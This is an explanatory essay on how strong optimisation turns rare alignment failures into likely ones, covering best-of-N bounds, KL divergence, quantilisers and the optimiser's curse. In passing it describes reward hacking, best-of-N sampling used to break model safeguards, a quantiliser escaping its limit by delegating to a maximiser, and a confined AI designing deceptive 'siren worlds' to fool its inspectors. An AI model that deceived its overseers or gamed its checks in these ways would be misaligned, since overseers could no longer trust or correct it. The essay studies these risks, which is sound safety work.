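# Whether High Confidence in an AI System's Alignment Survives a Strong Search over Many Candidates

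## The argument that optimisation amplifies small failures

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Nobody can yet determine a modern system's goals by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it, so developers rely on indirect evidence. They test the system, study its answers, look for suspicious patterns in its internal workings, and combine the results into an argument that it is aligned well enough to use. The argument and its evidence together are called an assurance.

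An assurance usually leaves some doubt, which can take two forms that people easily confuse. One is a failure rate, the share of cases that turn out bad when drawn at random from a stated distribution. For example, a developer might report that a model misbehaved in 1 of 10,000 test conversations, where the distribution is the mix of conversations the developer tested on. The other is a credence, a degree of belief in a single claim. A developer might be 99.99% sure that a training method gives models the right goals, but no one could check that figure by counting. In most areas of life, either figure would be enough assurance.

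In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant argued that figures like these should not settle the question for AI, because optimisation can make a rare outcome the usual one. Garrabrant, then a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published the argument as a short post on the forum LessWrong. One later reviewer called it one of the main explanations of the alignment problem they send to people. The mathematics is elementary, but it assumes a particular picture of optimisation.

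### Optimisation as selection

In this argument, optimising means searching through a set of options, called candidates, and favouring those that score high on some measure. In the simplest version, someone draws N candidates at random, scores them all and keeps the best. The larger N is, the stronger the optimisation pressure. Some researchers measure this pressure in bits, as the base-two logarithm of N, so choosing the best of a million candidates amounts to about 20 bits.

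Few real searches draw candidates at random. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments, each meant to improve the score slightly, and it reaches configurations that random drawing would almost never find. A formula in *The power of selection* (2022), a mathematical essay on picking the best of many random draws, gives a rough idea of how much a cleverer search can gain. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of four independent, equally important parts, each following a bell curve. Someone who draws 1,000 whole candidates and keeps the best can expect a score about 3.2 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average. Someone who can choose the best of 1,000 for each part separately can expect about 6.5, twice as much, because the gain grows with the square root of the number of parts. Fewer than one random candidate in ten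 billion scores that high. A search can therefore apply much more selection pressure than the number of candidates it examines would suggest.

A search usually scores candidates on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as an exam mark stands in for knowledge. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking the thing it stands for once someone optimises it. CeSIA's *Optimization*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny useless ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made useless lumps of steel. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law in 2018. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. In the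 extremal variant, the search reaches unusual cases, where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were in ordinary ones. In the causal variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as a hospital would if it noticed that recovering patients walk more and ordered every patient to walk. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own aims learns what the proxy is and games it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not resemble what the original law was about. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the law's severity depends critically on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large.

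### Searches over models, plans and inputs

AI involves at least three searches of this kind, and "only one in a million is bad" means something different in each.

Developers search over trained models when they train several versions with different data, settings or random starting points, test them, and release the one that does best. A candidate here is a trained model, and the failure rate is the share of bad models among all those the process could have produced. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, which limits the number of candidates. Adapting an existing model can be much cheaper, and Gan and Isola (2026) describe a way to do it that is literally a search. They make random changes to a trained model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and look for variants that are good at a particular task, such as mathematics or chemistry. Good variants occupy a tiny fraction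 of the nearby weights around small models, but they are so dense around large models that random sampling soon finds some. When variants are this easy to produce, a developer can compare far more of them than anyone could train from scratch.

Deployed systems search over plans. A chess program examines many sequences of moves and plays the one it rates highest, and an AI agent may sketch several ways to finish a task and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Here, the failure rate is the share of possible plans that would do harm. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished this search from the developer's. Training optimises the model, but the trained model may also be an optimiser that searches internally for whatever scores well on its own objective, a situation they named mesa-optimisation.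 The two searches can therefore use different scores, because the developer goes by test results while the system ranks plans by whatever objective it ended up with. The system also runs a new search for every task, so over its working life it may consider far more candidates than its developer compared.

Anyone who can give a system inputs can search for ones that make it fail. An attacker tries different phrasings until the system does something forbidden, and a safety tester does the same in order to report it. Here a candidate is an input, and the failure rate is the share of inputs that lead to bad behaviour. Researchers use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs crafted to fool a model, often through changes a person would hardly notice. The searcher can also be an AI system. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) discusses this possibility in a dialogue between two invented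 characters. One fears that any function learned by trial and error has odd regions, which look normal to the AI but not to people, and that a powerful system will find them as it optimises. The other replies that such brittleness is an empirical claim, and cites striking evidence against it.

### The largest of a million numbers

Garrabrant wrote his post to explain why groups such as MIRI and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI spend time on pure mathematics and proofs when the stakes seem to call for experiments. He opens with a number puzzle that a scientist would answer at once but a mathematician would call unsolved. He grants that he would want the scientist to deal with an asteroid, a plague or global warming, but he argues, using two examples, that alignment is different because optimisation amplifies small failures.

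A random number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4, or 1 in 30,000. (The post gives 0.006%, which is the chance of landing above 4 or below -4.) The largest of a million independent draws has a practically 100% chance of exceeding 4.

If a single draw exceeds 4 with probability *p*, the largest of N draws exceeds 4 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. That is about 3% for 1,000 draws and about 96% for 100,000. SAS's *Extreme values* (2019), a worked example from the statistics software company, gives 27% for 10,000 draws and puts the typical size of the largest draw at about 3.2 for 1,000 draws, 4 for 20,000 and 5 for two million. The largest draw therefore grows slowly, while the chance of passing a fixed threshold can go from small to nearly certain when the number of draws increases a hundredfold.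 If something broke at 4, a person who had tried a few hundred draws would have had little warning.

Each number in the pile is as unlikely to exceed 4 as it was before, and only the rule for picking one has changed. The search gets exactly what it scores, so no proxy fails and the effect is more basic than Goodhart's law. The effect does depend on the search selecting for the rare property itself, which here is being larger than 4. The chance that the chosen number's tenth to thirteenth decimals are all sevens, for example, is still 1 in 10,000 when the largest number is picked.

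### A target that is slightly off

The second example is a search through a million random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, for the one furthest from 0.499. A perfect search would choose 1, because it is 0.501 away and 0 is 0.499 away. If 0.499 were changed to 0.501, a perfect search would choose 0.

How much this matters depends on the number of draws, N. With the target at 0.499, any number above 0.998 is further from the target than any number below it can be. Each draw has a 1 in 500 chance of landing above 0.998. If at least one does, the search picks a number close to 1. If none does, all the draws lie in a range centred on the target, so the search is equally likely to pick a number from either side. The chance that it picks one on the side of 1 is therefore 1 − ½ × 0.998^N.

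| Number of draws | Chance of ending up on the side of 1, target 0.499 | The same chance, target 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With ten draws, the strip is nearly always empty, and an error of 0.002 in the target has little effect. With a million draws, about 2,000 numbers fall into the strip, and the same error determines the result. Garrabrant describes this as a steep phase shift, in which a small change in the target barely affects the result of a weak search but moves the result of a strong one to the opposite end of the range. CeSIA reports comparable jumps in reward hacking, where a system collects reward in ways its designers did not intend. It says that a moderate increase in optimisation power sometimes increases this behaviour drastically.

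The example proves that a strong search can be extremely sensitive to a small error, but whether the error matters depends on the case. Suppose the search should find the number between 0 and 1 that is farthest from 0.501, but uses 0.499 by mistake. It then returns 1 instead of 0. Since 1 is 0.499 away from the correct target and 0 is 0.501 away, the result scores less than half a percent below the best available. That loss is negligible if only distance from the target matters, but the mistake is a complete failure if 0 is safe and 1 is not.

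### The gap between 99.99% and 100%

Garrabrant uses the two examples to draw what he calls a very rough approximation, that scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, while mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. Someone who will encounter only one random candidate has little use for the mathematician's skill, because a 99.99% chance that the candidate is safe is for that purpose as good as certainty. The difference matters when a search covers a million candidates and favours the flaw. If each candidate is safe with probability 99.99%, about a hundred are bad and the search could find one, whereas at 100% there are none to find. A few hundred random tests would probably not distinguish the two cases. Garrabrant therefore argues that strong optimisation requires a mathematician's precision, even from people who only want an approximately right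 result.

He attached three notes to guard against misreadings. His claim is about optimisation in general, not only about adversaries who set out to make a system fail. Picking the largest number from a pile distorts small probabilities even though no hostility is involved. He also thinks that experiments remain necessary, and asks only that scientists pay some attention to how mathematicians think. Finally, he considers certainty that an AI system will be safe "an impossibly high standard", and wants instead a deep formal understanding of the sort that engineers now have of steam engines and rockets.

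The comparison with rockets fits poorly with the distinction between 99.99% and 100%. One reader replied under the post that engineers understand rockets the way a physicist would, knowing that they can ignore gravitational waves without needing a proof that no exception exists. Another reader took Garrabrant to mean something milder, that developers should have at least some understanding of how their systems work. Hardly anybody disputes that. But the two examples give this milder claim less support, because they are about precision, and a developer could understand a system rather well without knowing whether its failure rate is one in ten thousand or zero.

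Both examples also make assumptions that do not hold in real AI development. They assume that the draws are independent and come from a known distribution, and that the scores are exact. Real tests of AI systems are noisy, and it is unclear what a search selects when part of each score is luck. An error of 0.002 is easy to state for a point on a line, but nobody has such a figure for an AI system's values, and it is unclear how wrong those could be before a strong optimiser produced something that no one wanted. Developers may also select models by the same alignment tests that they rely on for assurance, or train on them, which raises the question of how much assurance a pass then provides. Plenty of useful technology fails occasionally without disaster, so a small failure rate must be good enough in some cases, and someone has to identify them. Other open questions are how many candidates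 a developer can compare before a failure rate of one in a million stops being reassuring, whether the same calculation applies to a credence about a single training method, and how anyone would measure the failures that matter if they are too rare to appear even once in ordinary testing.

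## How much search a given level of confidence can bear

Suppose a developer has a million candidate models and is 99.99% confident in them. If she means there is a 99.99% probability that none of the million is bad, then even a search that looks only for bad models has at most a 0.01% chance of returning one, since it can do so only if the set contains one. But if she means that 99.99% of the models are good, then about a hundred are bad, and a search that favours those will find one.

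The claim that all million models are good is far stronger. If models fail independently, a developer can be 99.99% sure of it only if the failure rate is about 1 in 10 billion. A search can still change her credence by producing evidence, such as a bad model, but any bad model it finds was already in the set.

### A number that probably does not exist

The puzzle at the start of *Optimization Amplifies* is about a credence of this kind. The number 4 is 100 in base 2, 11 in base 3 and 10 in base 4, so it needs only 0s and 1s in all three. The smallest number above 1 that needs only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 82,000, which is 1431344 in base 6. Garrabrant asks for a number that also works in base 6, and nobody knows of one. The online encyclopedia of number sequences (OEIS) has an entry titled *Smallest number > 1 whose representation in all bases up to n*, which stops at 82,000 and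 calls it a plausible but unproved conjecture that the list ends there.

Garrabrant's scientist is sure that no such number exists, based on a short probability estimate. There are 2^(n−1) numbers with n digits in base 6 that use only 0s and 1s, since the first digit must be 1. Each has about 1.11n digits in base 5. If those digits behaved like random ones, each would be a 0 or a 1 with probability 2/5, so the expected number of n-digit numbers that also use only 0s and 1s in base 5 is about half of 0.72^n. Requiring the same in bases 3 and 4 lowers the 0.72 to about 0.15. Garrabrant reports that people have checked all numbers up to 2,000 digits. Even with the base 5 requirement alone, the expected number of solutions beyond that point is less than 1 in 10^280.

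Mondot (2008), in *Numbers that can be written in bases 2, 3, 4, and 5*, listed only 0, 1 and 82,000. In 2015 Alex Klinkhamer extended the search to 11 million decimal digits and found no others. Any solution for bases 2 to 6 would also have to be on that list.

One reader of Garrabrant's post objected that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, arguing that building a superintelligence won't change whether the number exists. The reader found betting the human race on the number's nonexistence attractive compared with the risks people usually attribute to advanced AI, and thought that some bets about alignment might be equally good.

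The objection is right about the number, and Garrabrant agrees. He writes that anyone forced to choose between a world that ends if the number exists and a world that ends with 1% probability should choose the first. His conclusion is about alignment, which he considers different, but the objection still raises the question of which claims about alignment resemble the claim about the number.

In the easier puzzle, with bases 2 to 5, 82,000 is the only whole number from 2 to 100,000 that has the property. Someone who tested a thousand of these numbers at random would have a 99% chance of missing it, and could truthfully say that more than 99.99% of them lack the property. A search for the property would still find 82,000. The scientist's argument about base 6 avoids this weakness because it adds up the chances over every candidate, and so allows for the strongest possible search. Neither testing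 a sample of models nor showing that bad ones are extremely rare does this. *Digit expansions of numbers in different bases* (Burrell and Yu, 2019) proves that the count of numbers up to n that use only 0s and 1s in bases 4 and 5 grows more slowly than any power of n, however small the power. The share of such numbers therefore falls towards zero, but the proof leaves open whether another number like 82,000 exists.

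The scientist's confidence also depends on the assumption that digits in different bases behave as if they were independent. *Integers with small digits in multiple bases* (2025) notes an obvious exception when one base is a power of another. (This doesn't matter here, since every number uses only 0s and 1s in base 2.) For sufficiently large bases with no common factor, and with all digits up to half the base allowed, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many solutions, and the paper proves a weaker version in which almost all the digits are small enough. This gives the assumption some support. But someone who had checked only the numbers below 78,125 would have used the same arithmetic to put the chance of another solution in bases 2 to 5 at a few percent at most, and 82,000 is such a solution. A sensible credence in the base 6 claim is therefore very high but well short of what 1 in 10^280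 suggests, because the assumption might be wrong.

### When a bad candidate is there, and when it is chosen

Suppose the confidence is stated as a failure rate *p*, and candidates fail independently. The formula for the largest of N random numbers then also gives the probability that at least one of N candidates is bad, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 9.5% with 1,000 candidates and 63% with 10,000. When the probability is small, it is approximately N × *p*. A developer who will accept a 1% chance of drawing at least one bad candidate can therefore draw about 100 candidates if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and about 10,000 if it is 1 in a million.

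A bad candidate in the pile does no harm unless the search picks it, and that depends on how the score ranks good and bad candidates. Three cases are easy to work out:

| Candidates drawn | Bad ones outrank all good ones | Score unrelated to badness | Bad ones rank last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 in 10^40 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 1 in 10^4,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 1 in 10^40,000 |

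The same amount of search can greatly reduce confidence that the chosen candidate is good, leave it unchanged or greatly increase it, depending on how the score ranks bad candidates. If bad candidates outrank all good ones, the chance of choosing a bad candidate equals the chance that at least one of the candidates is bad. If the score is unrelated to badness, the chance stays at *p* however many candidates the developer draws. If bad candidates rank last, one can win only when all N are bad, which has probability *p*^N.

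*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for all these cases. It covers best-of-N selection, where a program samples N answers to a prompt from a language model and returns the one with the highest reward. The probability that the program returns a particular answer is the share of answers that score no higher, raised to the power N, minus the share that score strictly lower, also raised to the power N. The same calculation works for a block of answers with neighbouring scores. For a block of bad answers at the top, the two shares are 1 and 1 − *p*. For a block at the bottom, they are *p* and 0.

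Bad candidates rank first when an attacker scores a model's answers by how fully they comply with a forbidden request. Beirami and colleagues cite two papers that use best-of-N as an effective way to break a model's safeguards. If misaligned models are no better or worse at arithmetic than others, a developer who picks the model that is best at arithmetic may be close to the case where score and badness are unrelated. A reliable alignment test would rank bad models last. Real scores also contain errors that change the ranking, and the next section examines their effects.

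Many real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and all the bad candidates are among the top-scoring 1%, mixed evenly with good ones. They then make up 1% of that group. The best of 10 candidates has about a 0.1% chance of being bad, the best of 100 about 0.6%, and the best of 1,000 about 1%. After that the risk stops growing, because the winner is almost sure to come from the top 1%, and the score doesn't separate good candidates from bad ones within that group. The effect of a stronger search on the risk therefore depends on the mix of good and bad candidates near the top of the ranking, which random testing hardly examines.

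### Failures that all candidates share

All these figures rest on the assumption that candidates fail independently. But models trained by the same method may fail together, for example because the method rewards every model for hiding its mistakes.

If a developer has a 1% credence that her whole method is broken and every model it produces is bad, her chance of ending up with a bad model is 1% whether she trains one model or picks the best of a thousand by any score. If each model instead had an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad model would be 63% among a hundred models and almost 100% among a thousand. Using a perfect alignment test to pick one of the thousand would eliminate the independent risk, but the shared risk from a broken method would stay at 1%, because there would be no good model to pick.

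The two kinds of doubt can combine, and then a failure rate alone is not enough to predict the result of a search. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that her method never produces a bad model, and thinks that if she is wrong, one in a thousand of its models is bad. A model drawn at random then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being bad. If failures were independent at that rate, the chance of at least one bad model among 10,000 would be 9.5%. In her case it is only 1%, and no search over this method's models can raise it further, because there are no bad models to find unless the method is faulty.

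The argument that optimisation amplifies small failures does not apply to confidence in a single training method, but it does apply if the developer searches over methods. Each method is then a candidate, and if a hundred methods each have an independent 1% chance of being broken, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. The developer risks choosing a broken one if broken methods tend to produce models that score well.

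### A limit on what selection can do

A developer often won't know how the score ranks bad candidates, but she can still limit the damage if she knows how much her selection can raise any one candidate's chance of being chosen.

Let D(a) be the probability of candidate *a* in a random draw, and S(a) its probability of being selected. Suppose that S(a) is never more than R times D(a). The probability of selecting a bad candidate is the sum of S(a) over all the bad ones, which is at most R times the sum of D(a) over the bad ones. The sum of D(a) over the bad ones is the failure rate *p*, so the selected candidate is bad with a probability of at most R × *p*. The same proof shows that, if harm is never negative, the selected candidate does at most R times as much harm on average as a random one.

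In best-of-N selection, R is N. For the search to return candidate *a*, at least one of the N draws must be *a*, and the probability of that is at most N × D(a). This holds even if the draws are not independent, as long as each one follows D. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 candidates, the chance of returning a failing candidate is at most 10%, close to the 9.5% that the worst ranking produces. With 10,000 candidates, the limit reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

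The proof makes no assumption about the score, so the limit holds even if the score is noisy, mistaken or chosen by an adversary. It does require the search to draw its candidates from the same distribution used to measure the failure rate. A developer who measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary conversations learns little about a search over strange inputs, because the search may reach inputs that almost never occur in ordinary conversations. For those inputs, D(a) is close to zero, and R can be extremely large.

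A clever search can also have an R much larger than the number of candidates it examines. The searcher in the previous section who took the best of 1,000 for each of four parts looked at only 4,000 parts. Each choice can make a given part up to 1,000 times more likely, so a particular combination of four can become up to 10^12 times more likely. A failure rate of one in a million would be easily low enough for a search that takes the best of 1,000 whole candidates, but it gives no guarantee against this search. Gradient descent, which improves billions of numbers at once, has no obvious R.

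### KL divergence measures an average

Researchers who train language models usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection has moved a model. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. A common form of reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty proportional to this divergence, to keep the model from drifting too far from where it began.

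For best-of-N, the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Many papers give this formula as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better answer almost every time. This only raises that answer's probability from 50% to nearly 100%, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that N samples are unlikely to contain the same one twice.

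KL divergence is an average, so it can be modest even when selection has made a rare disaster common. If 1 in 10,000 answers is bad, a selection rule that returns a random bad answer half the time and a random good one the other half has a KL divergence of about 3.9 from the original distribution. Best-of-N with 135 samples has about the same divergence if answers seldom repeat, yet it returns a bad answer at most 1.35% of the time. Knowing the divergence alone is therefore not enough to tell a failure rate of 1.35% from one of 50%.

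An assurance needs a limit on the largest ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, and best-of-N has a firm limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives limits for the Rényi divergences, a family of related measures with an adjustable setting that gives large ratios more or less weight. As that setting increases, the limit for best-of-N approaches log N, which corresponds to a largest ratio of N. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such fixed limit. Its ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential function of the reward, so a rare answer with a very high reward can become far more likely.

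A developer may not have to give up much reward to get the firmer limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the greatest reward that any method can gain for a given KL divergence, and reports that best-of-N came close to it in tests that also included two popular forms of reinforcement learning. Each additional sample also brings less benefit. Beirami and colleagues showed that the chosen answer beats a single random answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 90% for 9 samples and 99.9% for 999. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, going from 9 samples to 999 raises the worst-case chance of returning a bad answer from 0.09% to 9.5%, so a developer who doubted the score would have good reason to use fewer samples.

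### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, designed an optimiser around this limit in a 2016 workshop paper. An ordinary maximiser takes the action with the highest expected score. Taylor's quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from it at random in proportion to the base probabilities. A 0.1-quantiliser picks a random action from the top 10% of the distribution. If *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions in the base distribution.

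Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before and rules out the rest, so R is 1/*q*. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves this formally, including the case where the cut-off falls in the middle of one action's probability. According to *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantiliser causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times as much. Harm here means harm that the score leaves out, such as a market crash caused by a system that scores only its trading profits.

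Taylor also proved that a quantiliser achieves the highest average score of any rule under which no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. It does this by giving the full increase to the top-scoring actions and no probability to the rest. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a plain-language account, considers this theorem the important part of the work, since modern training methods already keep models close to a base model. It adds that taking the best of N samples is simpler and almost as good. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 samples averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a 0.01-quantiliser with the same R of 100 averages 2.7.

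Keeping the guarantee means giving up the higher score that a stronger search would have reached. The next table assumes a bell curve again and a base distribution in which 1 action in 10,000 is bad.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | R | Highest possible chance of a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 100 | 1% |
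| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 10,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold cut in *q* multiplies the possible hidden harm by ten and adds less to the score than the one before. Moving from a *q* of 0.1 to 0.01 gains 0.9 standard deviations and raises the possible hidden harm by 90 times the base average. If score and harm are measured in the same units, the guaranteed result improves only when the average hidden harm of ordinary actions is below about 0.01 standard deviations. *When to use quantilization* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a bell curve. If ordinary actions carry any hidden harm, full optimisation is practically never the best choice for someone who wants a guarantee, and plain imitation often is. Quantilising is the best choice when the base distribution contains actions that are fairly common and substantially better than the average one.

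The guarantee also requires that the effects the score misses be mostly harmful. Carey compared three cases. If hidden harm can be unlimited but hidden benefit cannot, quantilising gives the best guarantee. If hidden benefit can be unlimited but hidden harm cannot, either imitation or full optimisation does better. If both can be unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee. In that case, people's ordinary actions might include some with terrible hidden effects, balanced by others with wonderful ones, and a quantiliser could keep the terrible ones in its top fraction and discard the wonderful ones. *When to use quantilization* treats this last case as the realistic model for a fully autonomous AI, because ordinary actions can have complex effects far into the future.

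Carey tested the idea in three simple computer games where the agent's score left out part of what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned its score for being far to the right, and an agent that maximised the score stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned its score for leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilisers learned from recordings of people playing, 380 for pinball and 3,835 for the robot, and outperformed the maximisers in all three games. The quantiliser that kept the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation with the robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

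Those results do not follow the theory closely. The guarantee applied only to pinball, where the hidden part of the value could only be a penalty, but the best result came from the robot, which had no guarantee. Carey attributes this to the proof assuming access to the base distribution itself, whereas the agents had only a sample of plays and learned to copy the best of them imperfectly. The top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games. The experiments therefore support the claim that mild selection avoids crude exploits more strongly than the claim that the factor of 1/*q* holds in practice.

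The base distribution is the weak point of the method, because the guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of the harm already in the base. If one ordinary action in a hundred is disastrous, a 0.01-quantiliser may choose disasters every time. MIRI acknowledged that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. A designer who wants superhuman results also needs a very small *q*. Picking plans as good as a person's best in a million requires a *q* of about one in a million, and the guarantee then helps only if people's plans are disastrous far less often than that. Nobody has measured the rate of disastrous human plans that precisely. In practice the base would probably be a model trained to imitate people, which adds the assumption that the model does not produce rare dangerous plans that people never would.

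Taylor showed that repeated choices are also a problem. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a 0.1-quantiliser chooses each one separately. Each step can become 10 times as likely, so the complete plan can become 10^10 times as likely as it would be for a person. If every step looks ordinary and only the combination does harm, the limit on single actions gives little protection. Quantilising the complete plan at once would restore the factor of 10, but the designer would then need a base distribution over complete plans. (A later section covers the separate problem of failures that accumulate when a system runs many times without any selection.)

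A quantiliser might also evade its own limit by building a maximiser and leaving the decision to it. MIRI argues that a quantiliser won't do this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. That argument stops working once people routinely hand difficult decisions to powerful optimisers, because an accurate model of human behaviour will then include doing so as an ordinary action.

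### Siren worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a thought experiment in which the candidates are possible futures and the score is human approval. People have confined an evil superintelligent AI so that it can only design future worlds and submit them for inspection, and any world the inspectors approve comes about. The AI would design what Armstrong called a siren world, which irresistibly attracts its inspectors while concealing terrible suffering. Any real future is far more complicated than the checks people could make on it, so the AI would have plenty of room to hide things.

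Armstrong then considered the same problem without the AI. Any siren world that an AI could design is already among the possible worlds, so a search for the one that best passes inspection might find it. He conceded that wonderful worlds might outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its horrors. But he thought the very top of the ranking would belong to worlds he called marketing worlds, which contain no hidden malice but are as persuasive as a world can be. Truly good worlds would rank lower because the people in them would not devote their effort to proving that they are happy.

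In an example from the discussion that followed, 1 possible world in 10^100 is acceptable, 1 in 10^120 is deceptive, and a deceptive world always ranks first if the search includes one. A random search through 10^101 worlds should include about ten acceptable ones. The chance that it has none is about 0.005%, and the chance that it includes a deceptive one is about 1 in 10^19. At 10^118 worlds the chance of including a deceptive one grows to 1%, and at 10^121 a deceptive one will almost certainly rank first. The result is therefore very likely to be good across a range of about seventeen powers of ten, from 10^101 to 10^118 worlds. A smaller search may find no acceptable world, and a larger one carries too much risk of selecting a deceptive one.

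Some commenters did not see why a smaller search would be better. A random sample of any size contains, on average, the same mix of acceptable and deceptive worlds, and among 10^121 worlds the acceptable ones still outnumber the deceptive ones by 10^20 to 1. One commenter pointed out that if human approval were unrelated to true value among the worlds that pass inspection, choosing the most approved one would on average be no worse than choosing one of them at random. Even if approval and value peak in different places, the most approved world need not be worse than average.

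The commenters are right about the mix, but the example does not depend on it. The larger search is dangerous because the example assumes that deceptive worlds always rank first, as does the first column of the earlier table. Without that assumption, the danger may disappear. Another commenter gave a reason to believe it. Worlds that seem good generally tend to be good. But once a world already seems superb, improving it further may be hard, while exploiting the inspectors' biases stays as easy as ever, so the final gains in approval may come mostly from deception. This is plausible, but it is only an intuition, since nobody has seen the top of such a ranking. The commenter added that the most approved world could still be very good, though not the best.

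The discussion also proposed taking the first world that passes inspection, a remedy that does not depend on how deceptive worlds rank. This amounts to picking at random among all the worlds that pass. About 1 in 10^100 worlds passes, so R is 10^100, and the chance of picking a deceptive world is 10^100 times 1 in 10^120, or 1 in 10^20, however long the search has to run. The method is in effect a quantiliser with a tiny *q*. The risk is acceptable only because the example assumes that deceptive worlds are far rarer than worlds that pass, and both rates are invented.

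Armstrong also suggested restricting the search to realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future, for instance, give about 33 million possible worlds. He thought a set this small would be unlikely to include a marketing world, and much more likely than a random set to include a good world, because people would have picked decisions that matter. His example of such a decision was whether to switch on a particular AI, and he added the crucial condition that none of these AIs optimises for human approval. If one did, choosing it would start a second, much larger search that isn't counted in the 33 million.

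## Choosing the best score among many noisy ones

The limits in the previous section are for the worst case, since they hold however wrong the scores are. A developer who knows something about the errors in her scores can predict the result of a search more precisely. The simplest assumption is that each candidate's score equals its true quality plus a random error. In this section, a candidate is a trained model or a set of written instructions that a model follows.

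### The optimiser's curse

Even if the error in each candidate's score averages zero, the highest score is too high on average, because a candidate with an error that raises its score is more likely to come first. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Many researchers call it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

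*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the highest-scoring candidate's score is, on average, at least as high as its true quality. Call that candidate W and the truly best one B. W scores at least as high as B, and its quality is no higher than B's, so W's error (its score minus its quality) is at least as large as B's. The measurements don't affect which candidate is B, so if they are unbiased, B's error averages zero. W's error must therefore average zero or more.

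The size of the optimizer's curse depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average, and with ten such options it is 1.54 too high. If the three options' true values are one unit apart, the average excess is 0.54. At three units apart it falls to 0.07, because the best option then wins 98% of the time. The 2006 article gave much lower figures for unequal options, but *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces those to a mistake in the simulation. An error that all candidates share causes no curse, because it doesn't change their ranking, but it makes every score wrong by the same amount.

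Suppose quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The best of 100 draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5, above average. Half of the variation in scores comes from quality, so half of the winner's lead does too, which puts its quality about 1.8 above average.

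| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

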